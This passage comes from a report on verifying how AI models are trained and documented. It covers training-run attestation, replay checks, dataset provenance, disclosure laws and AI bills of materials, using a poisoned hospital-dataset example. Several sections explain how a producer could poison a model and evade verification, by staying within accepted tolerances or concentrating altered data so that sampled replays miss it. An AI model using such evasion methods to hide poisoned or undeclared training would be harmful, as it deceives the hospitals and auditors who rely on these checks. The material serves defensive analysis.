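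4. The Intel hardware signs a report that contains all these hashes, which a user can check against reference values from Intel and NVIDIA.

Large datasets complicate the third step because they do not fit in protected memory. The program instead reads records in random order from ordinary storage, where the machine's operator could alter them during the run. The system hashes each record as it arrives and combines the hashes into a total that does not depend on their order.

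Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11 per cent for common operations. They say they aimed for a low overhead compared with other work inside enclaves, so the figure may leave out the overhead of the enclave itself. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for the final exchange of evidence on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H200. Cloud companies already rent out this hardware, but the systems that use it to produce evidence about training are still prototypes.

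The hospitals would have to trust Intel, NVIDIA and whoever can physically reach the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (clues, such as timing, that can leak secrets) from their analysis. SLSA's draft *Build Environment track*, which would add enclaves at its top level, accepts the same risks. If the firm trained on a server in its own office, the people with physical access would be the ones whose account the hospitals wanted to check. A rented enclave in a cloud company's building would provide better evidence.

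Model size is a further limit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that large models do not fit on a single machine, let alone in its enclave, and that many of the specialised processors used in training have no enclave. SLSA's draft has a section on builds spread over several machines, but it is still unwritten and marked "TODO".

### Why rebuilding works poorly

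SLSA lets a platform produce its signed record from a later rebuild. This rarely suits a large model, because retraining is expensive and rounding differences keep two training runs from matching. Rounding can make even a sum of three numbers depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Engineers can force every processor to add numbers in the same order, but this slows training down. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *OVIG* that exact replay added 4.75 times as much extra computation as their own method, which accepts small differences. However, a dishonest producer who knows how large a difference is accepted can try to keep a manipulation just within that limit.

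### Replaying parts of the run

Researchers have tried since at least 2021 to reduce the computation such checks require. Under proof-of-learning, proposed that year, the producer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between copies. A checker starts from one copy, repeats the training steps up to the next, and measures how far the result is from the saved copy. Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, relies on models doing unusually well for a while on examples they have just seen. The saved copies therefore contain traces of which data the model saw and roughly when.

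Later studies found weaknesses in both methods. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that proof-of-training-data could not reliably detect undeclared data, since a model can show all the expected traces and still have learned from other data. Su and colleagues attacked both methods with small changes to the training that altered chosen predictions but barely affected the model's overall scores, and each method failed in at least one setting.

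Su and colleagues' own method is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company saves the model at intervals and records hashes of the saved copies on a blockchain, where it cannot change them later. Once the hashes are recorded, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will replay. The committee checks whether its gradients, the adjustments computed at each training step, differ from the company's by more than honest runs on different processors differ from each other. No attack in the tests succeeded, and the checks added 14.3 per cent to the computation, excluding the one-off work of measuring honest differences.

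The customer has to trust that most of the committee is honest. The method also offers no privacy when the committee replays an interval, which would be a serious problem for a firm handling patients' letters. Jin and colleagues avoid the privacy problem by replaying the sampled parts inside an enclave. Training runs at close to normal speed on ordinary processors, and each replayed part is small enough to fit in protected memory.

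Liu and Sharma record every update instead of saving occasional copies. For each update, their software stores a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights. It also replays a random 1 per cent of the updates as training proceeds. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times the memory. The tests detected nearly all attacks that were large enough to poison a model.

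Those tests spread the attacks evenly over the run, which makes them easier to detect. If the software replays each update with probability p, and a replay always exposes cheating, the chance of catching a producer who cheats on k updates is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1 per cent and the firm's engineer scatters the 200 undeclared letters over 200 updates, the chance of detection is 87 per cent. If the engineer packs them into 10 updates, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Replaying a fifth of all updates would raise it to 89 per cent, but would require 20 times as many replays.

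Liu and Sharma's fast version also depends on the producer being unable to imitate or modify a scrambled program that runs on the producer's own machine. The producer could study that program indefinitely, so this seems a weaker basis for trust than an enclave in someone else's building. Liu and Sharma have opened a public leaderboard where developers can post certified runs, which may show how well the scheme holds up.

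### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a producer prove mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data or the weights. This would remove the need to trust either hardware or a committee. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning. The producer commits to the data in advance, because statistical tests on a finished model cannot reliably show whether a given record was in its training data.

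Proving how a large model was trained still takes far too much computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it runs for a long time, involves randomness, and each step depends on the last. Even proving a single answer is slow. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had produced one token, which is a word or part of a word.

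A perfect proof would also leave the producer free to choose the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a producer can duplicate records in the training data to attack a scheme for proving that training protected people's privacy. One possible remedy is for each person in the dataset to sign their own record, though nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently and securely. In the firm's case, the four hospitals that supplied the letters could sign them instead, but they would have to remove the patients' names first, because the signatures would no longer match if the vendor removed the names afterwards.

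## How is the origin of training data established?

An enclave or an outside observer can confirm that the firm fine-tuned its model on the dataset with hash D, but neither provides evidence of where the dataset's 60,000 letters came from. That evidence has to come from the people who collected, cleaned and labelled the letters.

### From the hospital to the training run

CoSAI recommends a manifest for every training dataset. Like a model's manifest, it contains hashes. It also lists each source with its exact version, its origin (such as a web address, a repository or a data broker), its contents, how much of them was used in training, and every change made to the raw data. The table follows the discharge letters through seven steps.

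| Step | In the hospital case | Entry in CoSAI's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The records systems of four hospitals | Point of origin |
| Licence or consent | Contracts that let the vendor sell the letters for training | None |
| Collection | An export of every discharge letter from 2021 to 2024 | Point of origin, in part |
| Filtering | A script that deletes duplicates and patients' names | Transformations |
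| Labelling | Nurses who mark the drug and dose in each letter | Transformations, if the vendor counts labelling as one |
| Mixing | Half the letters from one hospital, half from the other three | Usage statistics |
| Version used | The third release, with hash D | Version identifier and hashes |

It is odd that the manifest has no entry for licence or consent, because CoSAI lists training on copyrighted or personal data without permission as a threat and gives complete provenance as the remedy. The vendor itself would have to add its contracts to the manifest. CoSAI also wants producers to protect the record of the mixing proportions cryptographically. Otherwise, someone with access to the training system could give a compromised source more weight without changing any of the data.

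Filtering is the easiest step to check. A script that deletes duplicates should give the same output every time, so an auditor with the raw letters can rerun it and check whether the result has hash D. CoSAI advises producers to log the operation, settings and tool for each change, which the auditor would need for the rerun. The rerun may not produce hash D if the vendor used a language model to find the names, since the model's output can vary.

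Labelling depends on people's judgement, so an auditor can't repeat it in the same way. CoSAI warns that human reviewers may introduce errors by accident or on purpose. If the vendor records which nurse labelled which letters, it can at least recheck one person's work without starting again.

### Data too large or too private to share

Storing a full copy of a large dataset for every version soon becomes expensive. Content-addressed storage, which CoSAI mentions, avoids this by naming each block of data by its hash. If a new release changes 3 of 600 blocks, the vendor stores only the 3 new blocks, and the new manifest points to those and the 597 unchanged ones. Anyone with the old manifest can still retrieve the old release exactly.

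The vendor can combine the hashes of all the letters in a Merkle tree. It hashes each letter, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂). It repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains. For 60,000 letters this takes 16 rounds, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. If the vendor corrects one letter, it recomputes only 17 hashes.

A tree also lets the vendor prove that one letter was in the dataset without showing the rest. Suppose the vendor publishes only the root, and a regulator later asks for a particular letter. The vendor supplies the letter and the 16 hashes (512 bytes in total) that the regulator needs to recompute the root from it. If the result matches the published root, the letter was in the dataset when the vendor published the root.

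Someone can still work out a short record from its hash by trying every possibility. Suppose each record holds only a date of birth and one of 10,000 diagnosis codes. Over a hundred years of birth dates, that allows about 365 million combinations, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in about six minutes. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it, and revealing the salt only along with the record.

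### What happened before the hash

A hash can show only whether data has changed since somebody computed the hash, so D is a correct hash even with the employee's 200 altered letters in the dataset. It would also be correct if a nurse had marked the wrong drug or the vendor had no right to sell the letters.

Some datasets contain only web addresses, and each user downloads the pages or images from them. CoSAI warns that these datasets are especially vulnerable because the content at those addresses may change. A hash of the dataset covers only the addresses, so two firms could both verify the hash and then train on different images. To prevent this, the collector has to hash each item when downloading it.

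The data can be traced further back if each hospital signs its own export. The hospitals don't have to remove patients' names before signing if an auditor can rerun the vendor's script on the four exports to connect D to their signatures. But the auditor would have to see the names, which the hospitals might not allow.

An easier check is to compare a random sample of the vendor's letters with the hospitals' originals. If 200 of the 60,000 letters were altered, a sample of 300 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one altered letter, and a sample of 900 has a 95 per cent chance.

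### Three ways to document a dataset

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with written answers to a standard set of questions about why it was created, what it contains, how the data were collected and cleaned, and what others may use it for. A careful datasheet can explain things that no fixed field would capture, such as why one hospital's letters mention a drug unusually often. But the answers are prose, so software can't reliably use them to accept or reject a dataset.

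Croissant, which the engineering consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a file format for describing datasets to software. It extends a vocabulary that search engines use for web pages. A Croissant file lists the dataset's files, with hashes, and describes the fields inside them, so that training programs can load the data without special code. An extension adds information about how the data was collected and labelled, mostly as free text. Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant files for many of the datasets they host, but a generated file can contain only what the uploader entered or what the site can infer automatically from the data.

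The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, focused on the history of business data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 of its members, including Walmart, Pfizer and Mastercard, wrote version 1.0.0 of its provenance standards, published in July 2024. Bobbit writes in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* that the Alliance identified eight essential areas of metadata, including a dataset's source, lineage, legal rights and intended use.

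OASIS took over the work in 2025. Its *Call for Participation* set the goal of tagging databases, tables and even single columns consistently. Tags this detailed would suit the discharge letters, because the text comes from the hospitals and the dose labels from the vendor's nurses, and the two might have different owners. The committee finished its first draft on 7 May 2026. OASIS (2026) reported six votes in favour, one more than the draft needed. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) set a 12 June deadline for public comments.

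| Scheme | What software can read | What people have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Nothing in a fixed form | All the answers |
| Croissant | Files, hashes, fields, licence label | Most of the account of collection and labelling |
| Data & Trust Alliance, now OASIS | Tags for origin, movement, integrity and quality | The contracts and other documents behind the tags |

A firm could use all three for the same dataset. Croissant is the most useful for confirming that the firm has the right files, and the OASIS draft is the most useful for applying automatic rules, such as refusing data with no stated legal rights. Both uses depend on someone having filled in the fields accurately.

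### How well the records survive

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre, carried out the first large audits of these records. In 2023 it traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 per cent and often gave the wrong one for the rest. A later audit covered nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80 per cent of the content came from sources that restricted commercial use, so the dataset licences often left out restrictions set by the sources.

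Those audits examined what the labels said. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether the files needed to support the labels were there. They studied the MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as the user passes on the licence text and copyright notices. The audit, published in February 2026, had five steps:

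1. The researchers collected the descriptions of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025. They kept the 148,729 models with at least one "like" and added the earlier models from which these were derived, for a total of 152,246.
2. They linked 39,942 of these models to 10,193 datasets, using the dataset names that producers had declared.
3. They searched GitHub, a site for sharing source code, for Python programs that mentioned the models. They analysed the code to confirm that each program really loaded the model, and dropped projects that no user had starred.
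4. They kept only complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. This left 124,278 chains, with 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.
5. They selected the 28,724 chains in which all three parts had one of the three licence labels. A scanning program then looked for a copyright notice and for at least 90 per cent of the licence text.

| | Number checked | Has licence text | Has copyright notice | Has both |
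|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample, only 7 had both the licence text and the notice. 907 of the applications used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model without the licence text. The likely cause is the design of the sites. GitHub users expect to find a licence file in every project, whereas Hugging Face users usually enter the licence in the header of the model's description page.

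Jewitt and colleagues then took the few datasets and models that had both items and searched for their copyright notices further down the chain. Only 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (27.59 per cent) and 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (5.75 per cent) preserved the notice. The 58 dataset links are too few to support much of a conclusion about datasets in general. The search also required an exact match apart from punctuation and capital letters, so it would have missed a reworded notice.

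These figures measure missing evidence more reliably than broken licences. The owner of a dataset doesn't break the MIT licence by forgetting to include its text. An application that downloads a model from the hub each time it runs might not be distributing a copy of the model, in which case it might not need to include a notice. Jewitt and colleagues say they are not lawyers and describe their subject as exposure to legal risk.

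In the first stage of the audit, only 136,890 of the 1,922,385 models, or 7.1 per cent, had a declared training dataset, while 29.6 per cent had a declared base model. Many of the models without a declared dataset are probably experiments that nobody else uses, since only 7.7 per cent of all models had even one like. Even among the 152,246 models that the researchers kept, they could identify a dataset for only about 26 per cent, either directly or through an earlier model.

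Even a declared dataset may be hard to find. The researchers could match only 10,193 of the 12,514 dataset names to datasets on the hub. A name also doesn't identify the version, so a firm that learns of a fault in one release can't tell from the name alone whether a model was trained on that release.

### Data written by another model

Suppose the vendor had only 50,000 real letters and used a language model to write the other 10,000. The origin of this synthetic data includes the model that wrote it, the vendor's instructions and any real letters the vendor supplied as examples. If the model had learned a wrong dose from its own training data, it could pass the error on to the firm's model even though nobody had tampered with the vendor's files.

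The vendor could record this with the same kind of signed statement that describes a training run. The statement would list the 10,000 letters and their hash as the output, and the model's root hash, the instructions, the example letters and the settings that control randomness as the inputs. It should also record who or what checked the letters, whether a nurse or a second model, and how many they rejected. Marking each synthetic letter would let the firm remove them all if the model later proved faulty.

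Many producers generate data with a hosted model. They can't hash its weights because they never see them, so the best they can do is record the model's name and version, the dates of use and the terms that applied, and keep the outputs. The company that runs the model may change it without notice, so the same version name might not always refer to the same weights.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires producers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to name any such model on the market whose output they trained on. If they trained on the output of other models, including their own unreleased ones, they must describe those models in general terms and include details of the models' training data if they know them and rights holders may need them. Without this rule, a producer could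 hide a source by training one model on it and a second model on the first one's output.

The rule doesn't cover models that only clean or enrich data, for example by writing descriptions of images. A security team would still want to know about them, because faulty descriptions could cause a new model trained on them to recognise images wrongly. The origin of text that a crawler collects from the web is even harder to establish. Some of it is written by models but seldom labelled as such, and a producer may be able to record only the address and the date.

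### What the law makes producers disclose

The European Union's AI Act has required producers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, they have until August 2027. Enforcement began in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office can check whether a producer has filled in the summary template correctly, but it will not check individual works.

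California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to the public since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics that producers must disclose, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain personal information, and when the producer collected them. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

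| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 | What a security team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Names of large public datasets; names of private ones only if already publicly known | Sources or owners | Every dataset, with its version and hash |
| Websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content; fewer for small companies | No separate list | Each page's address, download date and hash |
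| Amount | One of three broad ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, with estimates for changing datasets | Exact amounts and mixing proportions |
| Processing | Steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether and why the producer cleaned or processed the data | Scripts, settings and logs |
| Synthetic data | Names or descriptions of the models that wrote it | Whether the producer used any | Model version, instructions and checks |

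The EU's middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two producers could tick the same box even if one had used nearly ten thousand times as much text as the other. The summary differs from a security record largely because the Commission designed it mainly to help copyright holders and other people exercise their legal rights. If the vendor announced that some of its letters contained wrong doses, a hospital couldn't rely on either kind of disclosure to find out whether a model had been trained on them.

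Early compliance with the EU rule was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries and found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement began seven months later, so the number may have risen since.

Hattingh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published summaries of their training data in California. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. This might give a consumer a general impression, but a security team couldn't connect any of the data to a particular model.

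Another Californian bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often doesn't exist and that developers can't realistically obtain it. The objection is much weaker when applied to a security record, because a producer can hash a web page when it downloads it, even if it can't find out who owns the copyright.

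### Why producers withhold more, and what they could offer

Producers most often object that their choice of data is a trade secret. Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Popular AI reports that xAI also argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

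Lawsuits give producers another reason not to disclose their training data. Jewitt and colleagues note that American courts have disagreed on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, a defence that the producer has to prove. In 2025 Meta largely won one such case and the legal research company Ross Intelligence lost another. While the law remains uncertain, a producer that publishes a full list of its sources may give future claimants evidence to use against it.

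Privacy can justify withholding the data, but it is a weaker reason for withholding all information about it. The vendor can't publish patients' letters, but it could publish the number of letters, their dates and a salted root hash. Security is also a reason against full publication, since an attacker could use a list of the websites a producer collects from to decide where to plant false text.

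The Commission responds to these objections by asking for more detail about some data sources than others. Producers are asked to say much more about public datasets than about licensed ones, because the owners of licensed data already know about the deal. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that producers answer individual questions from copyright holders about websites missing from the published list.

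Confidential inspection would allow more detail. CoSAI suggests that good records could support audits by third parties, who might see the full manifest under a duty of confidentiality and publish only their conclusions. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for health data that refers to the source datasets and states the conditions for access to them. An approved auditor could follow the reference to the data, which would stay in its secure environment.

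Security teams could adapt the Commission's idea of answering questions on request. A hospital might ask a supplier whether the dataset with hash D was among its training data and receive a signed yes or no, without seeing the rest of the list. But if the supplier had removed a single letter from the dataset before training, the hash would be different and the supplier could truthfully answer no. The supplier could give a useful answer only if it had also recorded the lineage of its own version back to the release it bought.

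## What belongs in an AI bill of materials?

Suppose the data vendor announces that the dataset with hash D contains false drug doses. Each hospital then has to find out which of its systems depend on that dataset, and it may run hundreds of systems from dozens of suppliers. Asking each supplier could take weeks. An AI bill of materials lists everything that went into a system, so the hospital can search for the dataset instead.

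The search follows links between entries. The inventory for the discharge tool lists the fine-tuned model with root hash R″ as a component, and the entry for R″ lists dataset D as an input. The hospital's software starts at D, finds everything made from it, then everything made from those things, and stops when it finds nothing new. If the firm had also compressed R″ into a smaller model for tablets, the search would find that model only if somebody had recorded the link.

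Hospitals have to run this search themselves, because an inventory lists what went into a product, not who bought it. The vendor may know it sold the letters to the firm, but probably doesn't know which hospitals use the firm's tool.

### The G7 list

On 12 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of what a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI should contain. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, presents the list as guidance on what organisations can reasonably expect. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the list is voluntary, unlike the parallel duties in the EU's AI Act.

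The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts 50 elements into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What they record | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the inventory, when and with which tool; how components depend on each other | The firm, on 4 November 2026 |
| System | 9 | The whole product, its intended use and where its data goes | Doctors' dictation goes to an outside service |
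| Models | 13 | Producers, hashes, lineage, training methods, licences | The base model and the fine-tuned model |
| Datasets | 10 | Contents, hashes, origin, sensitivity, licences | 60,000 letters, marked as medical records |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to any hardware inventory | Runtime libraries, drivers, processors |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy, known vulnerabilities | Access controls, filters on the notes |
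| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results; operating figures | Resistance to manipulated notes; hours of downtime |

The last cluster has no element for how often the tool gets a dose right. The firm would have to put that figure in the model's description or in a linked document. The group also considered an element for how much an AI system may decide on its own, but left it out for now.

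### The fields that carry provenance

The inventory's author is whoever ran the tool that generated it, and the producer is whoever made the component. These can be different organisations. If a firm supplied no inventory and a hospital generated one by scanning the firm's product, the hospital would be the author and the firm the producer. The hospital's signature on the inventory would not be evidence that the firm agrees with the contents.

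The G7 definition of the model hash, borrowed from ordinary software, doesn't specify what to hash. It gives the weights, the model file or other related files as examples. For the same model, one firm might hash only the weights while another gives the root hash of the whole manifest, so a search for one value wouldn't find the other. Both firms should state how they computed the hash.

Lineage has no element of its own. It falls under "model description", along with the model's capabilities and limitations, so a producer could describe it in a sentence that software can't reliably interpret. The metadata cluster also has a dependency relationship, which records that one component includes another or is largely derived from it. Lineage is better recorded there because a search can follow these links.

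The list is weakest on the link between models and their training datasets, which the poisoning search needs most. No element in the models cluster identifies the datasets used to train a model, and the definition of the dependency relationship mentions only software. A supplier with five models and nine datasets could fill in all 50 elements without showing which dataset went into which model. The sensible remedy is to use the dependency relationship for datasets as well.

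Dataset provenance covers where the data came from, who created it, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. For synthetic data, it also covers how the data was generated. The datasets cluster's own dependency relationship lists the software used to make the dataset and any earlier dataset it was derived from. There is no element for the mixing proportions that CoSAI wants producers to record.

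### The general rules for software

An AI system is also software, so its bill of materials needs the general software elements as well as the G7 ones. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) on 29 July with agencies from 13 other countries, replacing a list from 2021. It has 17 data fields, ten of them new, including the component's hash and licence and the author's signature. The inventory should now cover every component, including the components of components, whereas the 2021 version required only the top level.

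However, an author may leave out files that are not code, so a firm that followed only the general rules might omit its datasets, and perhaps even its weights. The two lists also differ on producers. CISA wants exactly one producer for each component, while the G7 group allows several for a model, such as the companies that pre-trained it and fine-tuned it. The hospital firm can satisfy both by listing the base model and the fine-tuned model separately, each with one producer, and linking them.

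Under both lists, authors should mark missing information instead of leaving a blank. Under the G7 list, an author writes "unknown" if the producer gave the model no version, or if the author can't access the file to hash it. CISA applies the rule to every field and separates what the author doesn't know from what the author is withholding. Authors should also have a process for recipients to ask about withheld security information.

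This distinction works for one supplier but can be lost further down the chain. If the laboratory refuses to name its training data, it should record the data as "withheld" in its own inventory. The firm doesn't know what the data is, so it records "unknown". A hospital that sees only the firm's inventory can't tell that somebody has the information and could be asked for it. The firm could avoid this by adding a note or linking to the laboratory's inventory.

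### SPDX and CycloneDX

Two file formats carry most of this information. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and its version 3.0 added separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets. Both sets appear in a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 5962. CycloneDX comes from the security foundation OWASP, which calls its AI version a machine-learning bill of materials. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format, so a hospital should expect to receive both.

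CycloneDX provides the link that the G7 models cluster lacks. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model. A "pedigree" field names version 0.9.0 of an earlier model as its ancestor and links to that earlier model's records. A separate field points to the training dataset, which has its own entry.

SPDX stores each link between two items as a separate record with a type. SPDX's *AI*, the specification for its AI fields, requires each AI package to have exactly one such record for the licence that the inventory's author has concluded applies. This licence can differ from the one the producer declared, which is useful because the labels on model hubs are often wrong or incomplete.

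*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial of the SPDX fields at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024. The fields covered every item on the company's internal checklist for developers, and staff could extract 60 per cent of the fields in existing model cards. The trial is good evidence that the format can record the information a company needs, but a supplier still has to find that information.

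### The hospital firm's inventory

A short version of the firm's inventory might look like this. The last two columns are not in either list of minimum elements, but they make the inventory much more useful.

| Entry | Value | Status for the firm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The firm | Verified | Its own signature |
| Fine-tuned model | Root hash R″ | Verified | The firm hashed the files |
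| Lineage of R″ | Made from R and D in run 4471 | Verified | Signed record from the training service, which the firm trusts |
| Base model | Root hash R, released by the laboratory | Verified | The laboratory's signature |
| Training method of R | Pre-training, then human feedback | On trust | The laboratory's model card |
| Datasets behind R | Unknown | Unknown | The laboratory declined to name them |
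| Discharge letters | Hash D, third release | Verified | The firm hashed the files |
| Origin of the letters | Four hospitals, 2021 to 2024 | On trust | The vendor's attestation |
| Removal of names | Vendor's script, run in March | On trust | The firm checked only a sample |
| Training software | Image with hash C | Verified | The firm hashed the image |
| Dictation service | Provider's name and version label | On trust | The provider's documentation |
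| Model behind the dictation service | Unknown | Unknown | The firm has no access to the files |

A hospital would need its own status column. The firm can recompute D because it has the letters, but the hospital probably can't see them and has to take the firm's word.

When the vendor announces the false doses, a search for D immediately finds the discharge tool. If the poisoned dataset were instead a public collection of medical web pages, the search would find nothing. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude from such a result that they are not affected, but the hospital can't, because the laboratory may have trained the base model on those pages. The search therefore needs three possible answers: "affected", "not affected" and "can't tell". For most widely used web data, the answer for a system built on a large language model will probably be "can't tell".

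### Do inventories become a formality?

Critics worry that suppliers will fill in the fields to satisfy a customer and that nobody will learn much from the answers. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) give this worry some support in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator collects whatever information is available on the model's page and scores the result out of 100.

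| Field | Share of inventories that include it |
|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Known technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average score of 54.31 makes the inventories look more informative than they are. Twenty points are for basics such as the name of the file format and a serial number, which the generator supplies itself. Even the worst inventory scored 46.6, so a customer who accepted any inventory above 45 points would have accepted all of them.

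The producers are not responsible for every gap. Many model cards describe the intended use, yet that field is empty in all 97,940 inventories, which suggests that the generator failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues accept that the generator's methods may affect which fields appear. Documentation habits also matter, as 65 per cent of models with a linked research paper named a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of those without one.

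A language model could fill some of the gaps by reading code and documentation. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that copies training settings and scores directly from a company's records and uses a language model for the rest. They rated 59 per cent of 124 fields in eight projects as perfect and another 32 per cent as good. The copied fields were consistently perfect, but the language model sometimes invented text. The model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and a current one would probably do better. But no model can recover a limitation that nobody wrote down, and an invented answer is worse than "unknown" because people stop looking for the real one.

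Recording the facts as they arise is more reliable, and the training platform built by Vandendriessche and colleagues does this. Radanliev and colleagues also collect information while the software runs, and match each component against databases of known vulnerabilities. In their own test in a simulated research environment, 96.2 per cent of the matches were correct. This figure doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the tool missed.

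The G7 group writes that an inventory "by itself is not sufficient" and wants organisations to connect inventories to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. CISA describes machine-readable advisories in which a producer states whether a flaw affects its product. The hospital firm could use one to announce that version 2.1 of its tool depends on the altered letters but version 2.2 does not. A hospital can test whether its inventories are a formality by choosing a dataset at random and timing how long its staff take to list the systems that depend on it.

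### Why tools disagree

Two tools can produce very different inventories of the same software. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Prado, Boinot and colleagues, one of whom works at ANSSI, ran three popular inventory generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with lockfiles, which list the exact version of every package a project installs.

| Tool | Packages found, JavaScript | Packages found, Rust |
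|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The JavaScript figures are low partly because Syft and Trivy are designed to leave out packages that developers use only to build or test a program, though neither does so consistently. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 development packages. Leaving these out might suit a hospital that only wants to know what is running on its servers, but it works less well for AI because a training library can corrupt a model without being installed at the hospital.

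The tools also identify the same package differently. For one package, Trivy gave the version number 0.1.3, cdxgen gave a 40-character code for a particular change to the source, and Syft gave a web address. A search for version 0.1.3 would find the package in only one of the three inventories. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty inventories, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the software has no outside components.

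None of the three tools filled in the supplier, one of the seven fields required since 2021. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in the inventories that GitHub generates. Across 10,000 popular projects in ten programming languages, no GitHub inventory met the 2021 minimum. In nearly every language, though, GitHub's inventories helped identify more known vulnerabilities than those of the other tools.

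Two inventories can be about equally complete and still disagree entry by entry. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that one pair of tools, gh-sbom and sbom-tool, agreed on no more than 25 per cent of the entries for any field. All the tools may also miss the same things. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 packaged software environments, 51 per cent of which contained software installed by hand. Well-known tools missed 30 to 70 per cent of those installations. They could likewise miss a model that an engineer copies onto a server by hand.

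Better rules could remove much of this disagreement. Prado and colleagues traced most of it to differing choices about what to include and how to name it. They want the standards to settle some of these choices and to require every entry to record how the tool found it. cdxgen already gives a confidence of 1.0 to a package from a lockfile and 0.25 to one it guessed from a file's name. The matter is becoming urgent because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require bills of materials for software products from December 2027, and a company's choice of tool could then affect whether it complies.

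Checking an AI inventory will be harder because training data has no lockfile, so a tester can't easily establish which datasets the inventory should list. CISA's minimum elements don't include checks of accuracy and completeness. CISA does suggest scanning the finished program for components that the inventory omits, which could reveal a missing library but not a missing dataset.

### Secrets and hosted models

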